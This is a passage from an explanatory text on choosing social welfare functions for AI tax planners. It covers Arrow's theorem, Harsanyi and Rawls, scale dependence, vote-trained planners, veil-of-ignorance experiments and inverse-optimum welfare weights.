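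Scoring systems avoid the contradiction by breaking condition 3. In Arrow's example, voters give four points to their first choice, three to their second, and so on. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points against 8 for z. If y drops out, x and z tie, even though all three voters ranked y below x.

Arrow called the five conditions value judgements and gave an example in which the third is open to doubt. People share out bread and wine fairly, with the wine-lovers taking more wine and less bread, and then all the wine is lost. Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not now get more than an equal share of the bread, since nobody can have wine any more, but he recognised that this was also a value judgement.

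### What information reopens the choice

Arrow's conditions allow a social welfare rule to use only people's rankings of outcomes. If outcome P would ruin one person and outcome Q would merely irritate another, the rule treats their disagreement like any other. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that acceptable rules become possible once they can compare different people's utilities. Measuring each person's utility more precisely doesn't help, because the problem is how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

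A designer who writes every agent's utility function can also specify how to compare utility between agents, so Arrow's theorem does not stop anyone from training a planner. Samuelson complained that non-specialists had mistaken the theorem for a proof that Bergson's social welfare function can't exist. Bergson's function can start from one known set of preferences, while Arrow wanted a rule that works for any set. Arrow had already argued that if Bergson's function must rank outcomes consistently for every possible set of tastes, the theorem applies to it too.

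We can also compare people without comparing their utilities, by asking whether anyone would rather have another person's bundle of goods and work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose one agent in Gather-Trade-Build has 120 coins and an otherwise similar agent has 100, but the first has built four more houses. The first agent would rather be in the second's position, because the extra coins don't make up for the extra labor. It judges both positions by its own utility, so the answer doesn't depend on how its utility compares with anyone else's. This test for envy violates Arrow's third condition because it involves imagining people in each other's places. It also has a drawback for tax planners, since there may be no efficient outcome free of envy when people differ in skill.

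Utility functions give more information than rankings, but they come with arbitrary units. Suppose policy X gives two agents utilities of 4 and 6, while policy Y gives them 6 and 3. As written, every function that passes the Pareto and anonymity tests ranks X higher, because swapping the agents in Y gives (3, 6), which is worse than (4, 6) for one agent and no better for the other. Yet this agreement doesn't survive a change of scale for agent 1:

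| Agent 1's scale | X | Y | Sum | Product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | (4, 6) | (6, 3) | X, 10 to 9 | X, 24 to 18 | X, 4 to 3 |
| Doubled | (8, 6) | (12, 3) | Y, 15 to 14 | X, 48 to 36 | X, 6 to 3 |
| Reduced by 3 | (1, 6) | (3, 3) | X, 7 to 6 | Y, 9 to 6 | Y, 3 to 1 |

The sum depends on the size of the units in which agent 1's utility is measured, while the product depends on where the zero of that utility scale is set. Doubling agent 1's utility or subtracting a constant from it never changes which action gives the agent the most utility, so its best choices are the same in all three rows. Therefore, no record of what agents do, however detailed, can show which row is correct.

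### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1953 that reasoning about risk could justify adding up people's utilities. He imagined an impartial observer who chooses for society with an equal chance of turning out to be any of its members. If the observer is rational, they maximise expected utility, which with equal chances is the average of everyone's utilities.

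But the observer's answer depends on how much they dislike risk. Suppose the observer has an equal chance of being each of the four people in A, B or C, and values coins using an isoelastic utility function. The calculation is then the same as for Atkinson's function, except that ε measures the observer's dislike of risk instead of the planner's dislike of inequality. A bold observer picks A, a more cautious one picks C, and a very cautious one picks B. The thought experiment therefore doesn't determine ε.

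Harsanyi's second argument, from 1955, needs no observer and assumes that the planner maximises expected welfare and is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone else is. Suppose a coin toss gives two agents utilities of either (10, 0) or (0, 10). Each agent expects 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain 5 each, and the planner must be too. Since the planner values the toss at the average of W(10, 0) and W(0, 10), W(5, 5) must equal that average. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of outcomes, so W must be a weighted sum of utilities, possibly plus a constant. The Nash product violates this requirement because it scores the certain outcome at 25 and the toss at 0.

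The theorem leaves the weights open. On the original scale, X wins if both agents have a weight of 1, but Y wins if agent 1 has a weight of 2. Both planners satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions. Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, that the theorem's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, which may differ from how well off they are. If someone's well-being rises in proportion to their coins but they are cautious about bets, the utility inferred from their choices may flatten out like a square root. Adding up those square roots gives extra weight to people whose well-being is low, so the total is not a sum of well-being.

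In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined a similar choice behind a "veil of ignorance" and concluded that the worst-off should come first. He argued that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities, and that they are choosing the conditions of their whole lives, some of which could be intolerable. Harsanyi replied that judging choices by their worst possible result would be absurd. A person who did so would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way.

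Rawls meant the principle only for the basic institutions of society, so examples from daily life don't refute it. But so much caution still has a drawback, since choosing B over C gives the poorest person 5 more coins and leaves the other three with 35 fewer between them. Rawls also applied the principle to what he called primary goods, such as income, liberties and opportunities, rather than to utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that economists were slow to notice this.

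Adding up utilities also draws objections when outcomes depend on chance. With equal weights, the planner is indifferent between giving a prize to one agent, giving it to the other, and tossing a coin for it. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives both agents a chance. The philosopher John Broome added a toss that gives a prize to both agents or to neither. Each agent has the same chance as in Diamond's toss, but the two always end up equal. A sum gives all four options the same score.

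For a planner that acts repeatedly, this becomes a practical matter. Hall and colleagues describe a task that someone has to do twice. Doing it alone costs an agent 10 and the other nothing, while sharing it costs them 8 each. The planner minimises the cost to the worse-off agent, but it can calculate that cost in four ways:

| Basis for finding the worse-off agent | Share both times | Take turns | Toss a coin each time | Toss once for who goes first |
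|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at each stage | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual cost at each stage | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected total cost | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual total cost | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Only the second row favours sharing. A planner trained on E[Σ γᵗWₜ] follows that row if Wₜ covers only what happened at step t, because this objective scores each step of each run before averaging. In Gather-Trade-Build, by contrast, W uses running totals of coins, so a good year can make up for a bad one. The choice between per-step amounts and running totals can therefore determine whether taking turns counts as fair, even though it looks like a routine coding detail.

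### What utilities leave out

All the functions so far judge a state of society only by the utilities in it, an approach philosophers call welfarism. Hall and colleagues show that, with at least three possible outcomes, three conditions are enough to require a designer to rank outcomes by a function of utilities alone. The conditions are the weak Pareto principle, a version of Arrow's third condition for utilities, and continuity (tiny errors in utilities don't overturn a clear ranking).

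A welfare function of final utilities leaves out how people came by what they have. Suppose two runs of Gather-Trade-Build end with the same coins and the same labour for every agent, but the richest agent got rich by building houses in one run and by buying up all the stone and reselling it in the other. Any such function gives both runs the same score, so neither desert nor fair procedure can affect it.

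Sen showed in 1970 that rights can even conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose a prude would most like nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it than have a neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each person may decide whether to read the book, "nobody reads it" ranks above "the prude reads it", and "the neighbour reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both people prefer "the prude reads it" to "the neighbour reads it", so the Pareto principle ranks it higher, which makes the ranking circular. Avoiding this requires limiting either the right or the Pareto principle.

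The prude's preference also raises the question of which preferences should count. Arrow compared a man who dislikes factory smoke on his land with one who is distressed by heathenism in Central Africa. The two preferences have the same form, so ignoring one is a value judgement. A planner that adds up utilities will weigh bigots' discomfort about a minority against that minority's welfare, unless the designer has already removed such feelings from the utility functions.

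Sen proposed looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Suppose two people share 24 coins, and one has an illness that halves the utility they get from any given amount. With logarithmic utility, a planner that maximises the sum gives 16 coins to the healthy person and 8 to the ill one, because the healthy person gets more utility from the same coins. Someone who cares about capabilities would probably give the ill person more than half, to pay for what the illness makes difficult.

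A welfarist can answer many of these objections by widening the utility function to include, for example, how much people resent unfair procedures or value their rights. This reply is weakest when people have adapted to bad conditions. Someone who has never had much may have learned to want little, and a welfarist would then count their contentment as a reason to leave things as they are. In Karten and colleagues' simulation, workers lose utility when a language model judges them dissatisfied with their taxes. A character whose biography made them undemanding would be easy to satisfy, so the planner could tax them more heavily than a character who complains.

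### A tax on height

Mankiw and Weinzierl (2009), in *The Optimal Taxation of Height*, test the standard approach by following it to a conclusion few people accept, a tax on height. Taller people earn more on average. In the paper's data on white American men in their thirties, those over 72 inches earned $17.28 an hour and those under 70 inches earned $14.84, a difference of 16 per cent.

Height is therefore a clue to earning power that nobody can change to avoid tax. The planner can transfer money from tall people as a group to short people without weakening anyone's incentive to earn. It then adjusts the income tax within each group. If utility is logarithmic in consumption, it should keep transferring money until average consumption is the same in every height group. By Mankiw and Weinzierl's calculation, the best tax on an income of $50,000 is $4,500 higher for someone tall than for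 someone short.

Changing the welfare function doesn't help much. Mankiw and Weinzierl use a plain sum of utilities, but note that a height tax would also be optimal under any welfare function that is concave in utilities, including the prioritarian functions, which a designer might have expected to be more humane.

They leave the reader to conclude either that governments should make more use of personal traits that predict earnings or that the standard framework misses something about justice. The framework could reject a height tax by counting tall people's resentment as a loss of welfare, but the tax would then become right again if tall people accepted it cheerfully. Most people who reject the tax would hardly think the answer depends on that. Diamond and Saez reject it because people in the same position deserve the same treatment. This is a principle about how the state treats people,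 and a planner that maximises utilities will respect it only if the designer adds it as a constraint.

### Who is in the sum

The designer decides whose utilities appear in W before weighing them. Mankiw and Weinzierl limited their sample to white men aged 32 to 39, and calculated wages only for those who worked at least 1,000 hours in the year. They did this to separate the effect of height from those of race, sex and age, which is reasonable in a test of a theory. Used to guide policy, the sample would leave out women, everyone of another race, and people without a job. Foreigners are usually left out too. If a tax raises the price of something people abroad need, the harm to them does not lower W when the model contains only domestic agents.

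Policy can also affect how many people will exist, which raises a further problem. A hundred people with a utility of 10 each have a total of 1,000, while two thousand people with 0.6 each have 1,200. A planner that maximises the total chooses the second population, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Maximising the average avoids it, but ranks a single person with a utility of 11 above the hundred people with 10. A third method subtracts a fixed amount, say 1, from each person's utility before adding up. That gives 900 for the small population and −800 for the large one, but it also counts the birth of someone with a utility of 0.5 as a loss.

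Even two mild principles, anonymity and Pareto, can conflict when there are infinitely many generations. Suppose the generations' utilities are 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. Swapping the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on gives 2, 1, 2, 1, and so on. Keeping the first in place and then swapping the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on gives 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, and so on. By anonymity, these swaps leave welfare unchanged. But the first generation is now better off than it was originally and no generation is worse off, so by the Pareto principle welfare has improved. Simulations avoid this contradiction because they end after finitely many generations or discount later utilities, though choosing a discount rate requires a judgement about how much later people count.

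### The choice as a design step

Some recent engineering work treats the welfare function as part of a system's specification. Hall and colleagues ask designers to publish, along with the result, the comparisons between people they consider meaningful, the function they chose and its weights. An electricity operator might declare that it adds up losses with equal weights because every customer has the same solar panels and tariff. A customer with different panels can then see which assumption to dispute.

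The choice of welfare function visibly changes the outcome. In one simulation, a server divides its transmitting power among three people watching videos. Maximising the sum of frame rates sends the power to whoever can use it most efficiently and leaves little for the others. The Nash product gives everyone equal power, and maximin pushes frame rates towards equality, however much power the worst connection needs.

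The procedure can't remove the value judgement, though, and more information makes this clearer. With little information, maximin may be the only function left. Designers who can compare both levels and differences may use (1 − γ) × the average + γ × the minimum, where γ is any weight from 0 to 1, not a discount factor. For the coins in A, B and C, A scores highest when γ is below 0.25, C between 0.25 and 0.6, and B above 0.6. Designers who knew everything about the four people's situations could still choose any of the three.

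Giving a planner a welfare function doesn't guarantee the outcome that function favours, either. In another simulation, a controller planned households' energy use several hours ahead and revised the plan at every step. When one power line lost capacity, the maximin plan spread the burden across all households. But with constant revision, the household hit hardest did even worse than under a plain sum, and total costs were 13 per cent higher.

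Hall and colleagues present their method as suited to decisions of limited scope, such as dividing today's energy among a fixed set of houses, where the system can soon make up for a bad allocation. They contrast this with distributing income fairly across a whole society, which is the tax planner's problem. A household can tolerate a slightly unfair hour of electricity more easily than a slightly unfair tax code, and people disagree far more about what they owe each other in taxes than about how to share electricity.

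Designers can also acknowledge the problem and choose a function anyway. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, cite Bergson and Samuelson on the need for value judgements, then score a society of six language-model agents as 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict. They use this score to search for the best written rules for the agents. The highest-scoring rules reached 91 per cent productivity without conflict. Rules that a language model wrote in one attempt reached 51 per cent with some conflict, and rules telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest reached 30 per cent without conflict. Survival was one third in each case, the highest the game allows.

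Readers can use the published components to check how much the weights matter. The winning rules do at least as well as the other two sets on every component, so they stay first under any positive weights. The rules written in one attempt, however, would drop from second to third, behind the helpful, harmless and honest rules, if conflict counted more than about 2.3 times as heavily as productivity, rather than the 0.4 times used.

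A designer of tax simulations can offer readers the same opportunity. For equality times productivity in Gather-Trade-Build, the designer would state that the score measures well-being in coins and counts a coin the same for every agent. It satisfies anonymity and the transfer principle but fails the strict Pareto principle. It leaves out effort, how agents earned their coins, whether they were free to refuse a trade, and everyone outside the program. The designer can then train a second planner on a function based on different value judgements. If both planners choose nearly the same taxes, people who disagree about the values can still agree on the policy. If the taxes differ, the designer can report the drawbacks of each and whom it benefits, and leave the decision to people with the authority to make it.

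## Taking the objective from votes, surveys or past policy

Designers who don't want to choose a welfare function themselves can train the planner to win votes, ask people about their priorities, or work out which values would justify the taxes a country already has. These methods use evidence about what other people want, but someone still has to decide whose views to collect and how to combine them. Those decisions can matter as much as the choice between maximin and a sum.

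### Training a planner to win votes

Koster and colleagues trained a planner to divide the fund in the public goods game. One player, the "head", starts each round with 10 coins. The other three, the "tail" players, all start with the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. The researchers compared the planner mainly with three fixed rules. The strict egalitarian rule pays equal shares. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what that player gave. The liberal egalitarian rule pays each player in proportion to the fraction of their coins they gave, so someone who gives 4 of 4 coins gets as much as someone who gives 10 of 10.

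Suppose the tail players have 4 coins each and give them all, while the head player gives 5 of its 10. The fund then pays out 27.2 coins:

| Rule | Head player ends with | Each tail player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 8.9 | 7.8 |

The liberal egalitarian rule is the best of these for the tail players, but the head player would have done better to keep its 10 coins.

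The researchers trained the planner on networks that imitated human players, adjusting its rule to win more of their simulated votes against a rival rule. To find a strong rival, they ran a tournament among a family of rules that differed in how much a player's own contribution counted towards that player's payout, and in whether contributions were measured in coins or as fractions of what players had. They chose the liberal egalitarian rule as the planner's opponent in training because no other rule in the family could win a majority of the simulated votes against it.

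The real elections used new groups of four people. Each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and then voted on which to play again for more money. If three of the four voted for a rule, it had a 75 per cent chance of being chosen, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

| Rival | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
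| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Planner trained on rational players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The learned rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. When all four players had 10 coins, it also paid generous players more than their proportional share. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that this helped people learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

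Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came from the more equal groups. It won 64.5 per cent of the votes when everyone had the same number of coins and 54.5 per cent when the tail players had 6 or 8. Under the most unequal endowments it won 47.4 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. This may be because withholding payouts from players who give too little can't induce the head player to give when the tail players have few coins. If all four players give everything, a rule that pays by fractions gives them equal shares, and an equal share exceeds the head player's 10 coins only if the tail players start with more than 5 each. Below that, the head player does better to give nothing.

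The planner trained on rational players learned with simulated players that maximised their own returns, instead of with imitators. When endowments were unequal, it paid out mainly to the tail players, who cast three of the four votes, and neglected the head player. A head player with 10 coins among tail players with 2 each holds 10 of the group's 16 coins, so when people in that position soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank and the tail players lost out as well. With equal endowments, the two planners' rules were nearly identical and the vote was close to even (47.9 per cent for the planner trained on imitators). The human data therefore mattered most when players started out unequal.

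For the last contest, 61 former players spent about an hour learning to act as referees and were paid £2 for each vote they won. They adjusted payouts to contributions less sharply than the learned rule did. They were slower to punish a stingy head player and gave too little to tail players who contributed most of what they had.

### What the votes leave to the designer

Koster and colleagues write that their method relieves AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, of having to choose an objective. The elections support part of this claim, since people could vote for any reason they liked. The training, however, needed a formula for the simulated votes. Pilot studies had shown that the best predictor of a person's vote was the payout relative to their endowment, so each imitator's probability of voting for the learned rule was

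P = 1/(1 + e^(−1.4 × d))

where d is the sum over ten rounds of payout divided by endowment under the learned rule, minus the same sum under the rival.

This formula forecasts how people vote, but it becomes a judgement about distribution once a planner maximises it. Suppose a simulated player is undecided, with P at 50 per cent. One more coin raises P to 67 per cent if the player's endowment is 2 coins, but only to 53 per cent if it is 10. Near a tie, the planner therefore gives a coin for a tail player about five times the weight of a coin for the head player. These are inverse-income weights based on starting endowments, which the planner can't change. The formula also counts only payouts from the fund. A head player that contributes 10 coins and gets 8 back raises its own sum by 0.8, even though it would have been 2 coins better off keeping everything.

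Votes record which option people prefer but not by how much. In a vote between the earlier distribution C = (25, 40, 55, 60) and D = (0, 41, 56, 61), three of the four people gain a coin under D, so D wins by three votes to one, although the poorest person loses everything and the total falls from 180 to 158. C scores higher than D on the sum, the Nash product and maximin.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method can favour a majority at a minority's expense, a problem known as the tyranny of the majority. They consider it less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as they do in real income distributions. That defence depends on the game's mix of players. With three rich players and one poor one, the same training could work against the poor player. Koster and colleagues suggest adding a term to the planner's objective that protects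 minorities, much as laws do. A designer might, for example, subtract λ from a rule's vote share for every coin the poorest person loses. D would then score 0.75 − 25λ against 0.25 for C, so C wins if λ is above 0.02. But no vote in the experiment determines λ, so the designer must decide how much the poorest person's loss matters.

The players came from crowdsourcing platforms in the United Kingdom and the United States. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that researchers who train on votes must decide which groups to sample and how to aggregate their preferences, and that counting votes leaves out much of what democracies rely on, including public debate and elected leaders.

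### Starting from a random rule

*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed some of these assumptions. Its method starts with a random rule and needs no rival rule for training. People play two games with the same rule and endowments, then vote for the one they preferred. The games differ only because people happen to play differently. The method fits a voting model to these votes. The model takes every endowment, contribution and payout in a game as input, so nobody has to specify in advance that relative payouts matter. The planner then learns to beat copies of itself in simulated elections. New people play under the improved rule, and the cycle repeats until the latest version no longer gains a noticeable advantage over earlier ones.

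This took seven cycles and 1,656 participants, at a total cost of about $40,000. After about a quarter as many games, the planner ended up with much the same rule as before, including the near-zero payouts for small contributions. In one test case, the tail players had 8 coins each but gave only 2, and the head player gave nothing. The head player's share of the fund fell from 17 per cent after four cycles to 6 per cent after seven. In a final election against the liberal egalitarian rule, the planner won 54.3 per cent of the votes, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p < 0.06).

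Two different training methods led to similar rules, which makes it less likely that the first result came from the relative-payout formula. But both studies used the same game and majority voting, so their agreement is weak evidence about other electorates or other ways of counting votes.

Repeated data collection also mattered, because models fitted to people who had played under early rules became steadily worse at predicting people who played under later ones. But collecting data repeatedly means that real people have to live under unfinished rules, which is acceptable in a game for small stakes and much less so for a country's tax system. Balaguer and colleagues suggest restricting the possible rules in advance or starting with a rule trained in simulation. They also list strategic voting and the dictatorship of the majority among the method's remaining problems.

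### Asking the people affected

Researchers can survey people about what they value before any planner exists. Tacchetti and colleagues describe participatory projects that did this for decisions about which charity should receive a donation, which patient should receive a kidney, and what a self-driving car should do in an imaginary moral dilemma. Such projects have stakeholders judge the options, then combine their answers using a voting rule such as the Borda count, a scoring system like the one in Arrow's example.

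WeBuildAI worked with an American non-profit whose volunteers deliver donated food. It built models of the preferences of 18 people, including donors, volunteers, recipients and staff. The models scored hundreds of possible recipients on eight features, such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. Such models are more informative than a single vote because they show what people care about, and they can be applied to donations nobody has yet considered.

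The composition of the panel can still determine which option wins. Suppose a panel must send a donation to a nearby food bank, a large shelter or a distant food bank in a poor district. Each member gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. Drivers rank the nearby food bank first, the shelter second and the distant food bank third. Recipients' representatives rank the distant food bank first, the nearby one second and the shelter third. With three drivers and one representative, the nearby food bank wins with 7 points, and the distant one gets 2. With one driver and three representatives, the distant food bank wins by 6 points to 5. The number of seats each group gets works much like a welfare weight, and the organisers have to set it before anyone votes.

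### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Stakeholders who know their own position may vote for their own interests. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested a remedy based on Rawls's thought experiment. Across five studies, 2,508 people did a tree-harvesting task. Each belonged to a group of four in which some fields had more trees than others. They chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which benefited the players with the richest fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others found out afterwards.

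In four of the five studies, people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged more often than people who knew their position, with odds ratios of 9.3, 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5. If half of the people who knew their position had made this choice, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent did so behind the veil. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the two options with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant effect. It had only 235 participants, so it may have missed a modest effect. But if the result holds, the veil's effect depends on the descriptions, and whoever writes them has some influence over the outcome.

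The researchers then gave participants a new position and asked whether they would make the same choice. The most informative cases were people who had benefited from their choice and would now lose by it. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged stood by that choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Of those who had chosen to maximise the total, only 29 and 33 per cent in the two groups stood by it when it no longer helped them. This is some evidence that the veil brings out a considered view, although the second choice was hypothetical.

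These results also bear on Harsanyi's claim that a choice behind the veil is a choice about risk. In the first study, people's attitudes to risk explained 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in their explanations accounted for 51 per cent. The comparison probably overstates the role of fairness, because participants explained their choices afterwards, and people who have just chosen to help the disadvantaged are likely to call that choice fair. In the fifth study, the veil led more people to mention fairness but did not significantly change what they chose.

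A bigger limitation for a designer who needs a welfare function is that people had only two options. Earlier experiments found support for mixed principles, such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the total, but Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer one. They also say that their evidence can inform the debate about which principle is right but can't settle it. Even if a designer fully accepts the veil as a fair procedure, these studies show only that people tend to favour the worst-off. They don't give the planner a value for ε, the aversion to inequality in Atkinson's function.

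### Learning a welfare function from judgements

A longer series of choices can narrow down ε. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, propose learning a policymaker's welfare function from past decisions. One of their examples is the closing of schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, which protected medically vulnerable people at a cost to students and parents. They assume that the function is a weighted power mean:

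M = (Σ wᵢuᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is person i's utility, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. With equal weights, p = 1 gives the average, values of p near 0 give the same ranking as the Nash product, and very negative values approach maximin. This is again Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, applied to utilities, with p = 1 − ε.

Suppose an official weights everyone equally and treats coins as utility. If the official prefers C to both A = (10, 20, 30, 140) and B = (30, 35, 40, 45), ε must lie between about 0.24 and 3.7, the range in which Atkinson's function ranks C first. Asking the official to choose between (10, 40) and (20, 20) for two people can narrow this range. The two are equally good when ε = 1, so an official who picks (20, 20) must have an ε between 1 and 3.7.

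If the weights are unknown, however, the last choice has another explanation. An official who doesn't mind inequality (ε = 0) but gives the first person three quarters of the weight would score (10, 40) at 17.5 and (20, 20) at 20. Concern for the poor and favouritism towards a particular person lead to the same decision here, and only more decisions can tell them apart. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the population when the weights are known, and slightly faster than the population itself when they are unknown. They warn that a whole country could require too much computation to be practical.

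They tested the method on the utilities of the 18 WeBuildAI stakeholders, but with simulated judgements. The researchers picked a value of p and a set of weights, then generated noisy judgements from them. The algorithm largely recovered both p and the weights, and its estimates improved with more data and less noise. With comparisons, the estimates of p were less certain when p was negative, probably because changes in p then made less difference to the predictions. It would therefore be easier to tell from the data that an official cares a lot about the worst-off than to tell how much. The test doesn't show whether any real official's decisions fit a power mean. Sen's measure, for instance, depends on ranks and isn't a power mean.

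The method also takes as given the utilities and a way to compare them. As in Hall and colleagues' procedure, if utilities can be compared only in limited ways, there are few functions to choose from. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) notes that, under conditions similar to Arrow's, the whole range of p is available only if everyone's utility is on a common scale with a meaningful zero, like weight or length. Searching for the best p therefore assumes such a scale.

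*Optimal Voting* (2026) evaluates voting rules by the average welfare of the outcomes they select, and measures welfare with a power mean. The best voting rule can therefore depend on the power mean's exponent, p, so a designer who uses voting to avoid choosing p may still have to choose it in order to pick a voting rule.

### Reading welfare weights off existing taxes

Economists can infer welfare weights from the tax system, which reflects many past policy decisions. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), Vidar Christiansen inverted Mirrlees's optimal tax problem in 1977. Mirrlees had looked for the best taxes under a given welfare function. The inverse-optimum method instead finds the welfare weights that would make the actual taxes optimal.

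For the top tax rate, this only requires rearranging Saez's formula, τ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a·e). Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the terms that contain G gives

(1 − G)(1 − τ) = a·e·τ

G = 1 − a·e·τ/(1 − τ)

Diamond and Saez's figures for the United States are a = 1.5, e = 0.25 and a top rate of 42.5 per cent. With these, τ/(1 − τ) is 0.74 and G is 1 − 0.375 × 0.74 = 0.72, which is the value given earlier for a defender of that rate.

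The same approach works at lower incomes. Bourguignon and Spadaro (2005), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, use the marginal tax rate at each income level to calculate the average weight of everyone above it, then compare these averages to find the weights in between. If the average weight is 0.8 for the richest 20 per cent and 0.7 for the richest 10 per cent, the people between them must average 0.9. The weights found this way are less reliable than the averages because they also depend on how quickly tax rates and the number of taxpayers change with income.

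*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) uses every US income tax return from 2012 to estimate the welfare weights that would make the country's income taxes optimal. The weights fall from about 1.15 for the lowest earners to 0.65 for the highest. A tax cut that gives high earners a dollar costs the government only about 65 cents, because they respond by reporting more income. Giving low earners a dollar costs about $1.15, because some of them adjust their earnings to get more of a tax credit for low-paid workers. A planner for which these taxes are optimal must weight a dollar for the poor about 1.8 times as heavily as a dollar for the rich. With logarithmic utility, a dollar for the median family would have about 25 times the weight of a dollar for the top 1 per cent.

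This gap may exist because American voters and politicians care much less about inequality than a planner with logarithmic utility would, or because they misjudged how people respond to taxes. Suppose a government believes that the elasticity of income is 0.5 and sets a top rate of 42.5 per cent because it values a top earner's dollar at 45 cents. An economist who thinks the elasticity is 0.25 would infer a value of 72 cents from the same rate, and so mistake the government's error about behaviour for generosity towards the rich.

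Taxes also reflect political power. In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) calculated the weights implied by each party's position. Every party gave more weight to middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. These weights hardly differed from those implied by the existing tax system. In an earlier version, Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016) argue that political considerations help explain why middle-income groups can lower their taxes at the expense of both the rich and the poor. A planner trained on these weights would move money from poor people to middle-income people, violating the transfer principle.

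Sometimes the inferred weights are hard to defend on any view. In Saez's formula, G is negative when the tax rate is above the revenue-maximising rate, which is 73 per cent with Diamond and Saez's numbers. At 80 per cent, G would be −0.5, and a planner that used this weight would count making rich people worse off as an improvement even if nobody else benefited. Bourguignon and Spadaro found that French taxes implied negative weights for the richest if labour supply was responsive enough, but considered the necessary response unreasonably large. However, the abstract of the published version, *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences* (2012), calls a scenario with negative weights plausible. A negative weight seems more likely to mean that a government misjudged how the rich would respond, or had some other aim, than that it wanted to harm them.

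A simpler objective can also imply surprising weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* describes a 2024 study by Backus and colleagues, which found that maximising consumers' total gains in money implies giving more weight to the welfare of people with high incomes. With logarithmic utility, for example, an extra coin adds 1/C to the utility of a person who has C coins, so a planner that values everyone's coins equally must weight each person's utility by C.

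Even if existing taxes reflected a society's values perfectly, using them to train a tax planner would be circular. The method picks the weights that make the current taxes optimal, so a planner with those weights could not improve on those taxes unless it had new instruments or its simulation behaved differently from the economy used to infer the weights. Recalculating the weights after each reform would create another problem, because *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) finds that weights which change with the tax system can rank policies inconsistently. Hendren also warns that the inferred weights depend on the economy and its current taxes, and may not apply to another country.

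Hendren uses the weights in a way that doesn't require anyone to approve of the current taxes. The weights also measure what it costs the government to move money between income groups, so they can be used to price a project's gains and losses. Suppose a project would bring rich people $100 and cost poor people $60. The gains exceed the losses by $40, so the project passes Kaldor's compensation test. But a tax cut that gave the rich the same $100 would cost the government only $65, and taking $60 from the poor through the tax system would save it $69. The government could produce the same gains and losses without the project and share out the remaining $4, leaving everyone better off than the project would.

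## Training the agents and the planner together

Once a designer has a welfare function, from whatever source, the planner still has to find the rules that maximise it. Its problem has the agents' problems inside it:

The planner chooses rules τ to maximise social welfare W(τ, π*(τ)), where π*(τ) is a set of agents' policies such that no agent could gain by changing only its own while the rules stay at τ.

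The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the planner commits to rules after accounting for how the agents will respond in their own interest. Evaluating even one tax schedule requires training the agents until they have adapted to it, which can take millions of steps. Doing this separately for all 1.8 billion schedules in Gather-Trade-Build is infeasible, so researchers often train the planner while the agents are still learning.

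### What goes wrong when both learn at once

Take a worker from the one-step test economy who earns 10 coins an hour, and suppose the planner only wants tax revenue. Ignoring refunds, the worker's utility function gives these results:

| Tax rate | Hours once adapted | Revenue once adapted | Revenue at the old 31.8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 24.1 | 121 | 159 |
| 71% | 19.4 | 138 | 226 |
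| 80% | 16.7 | 134 | 255 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 318 |

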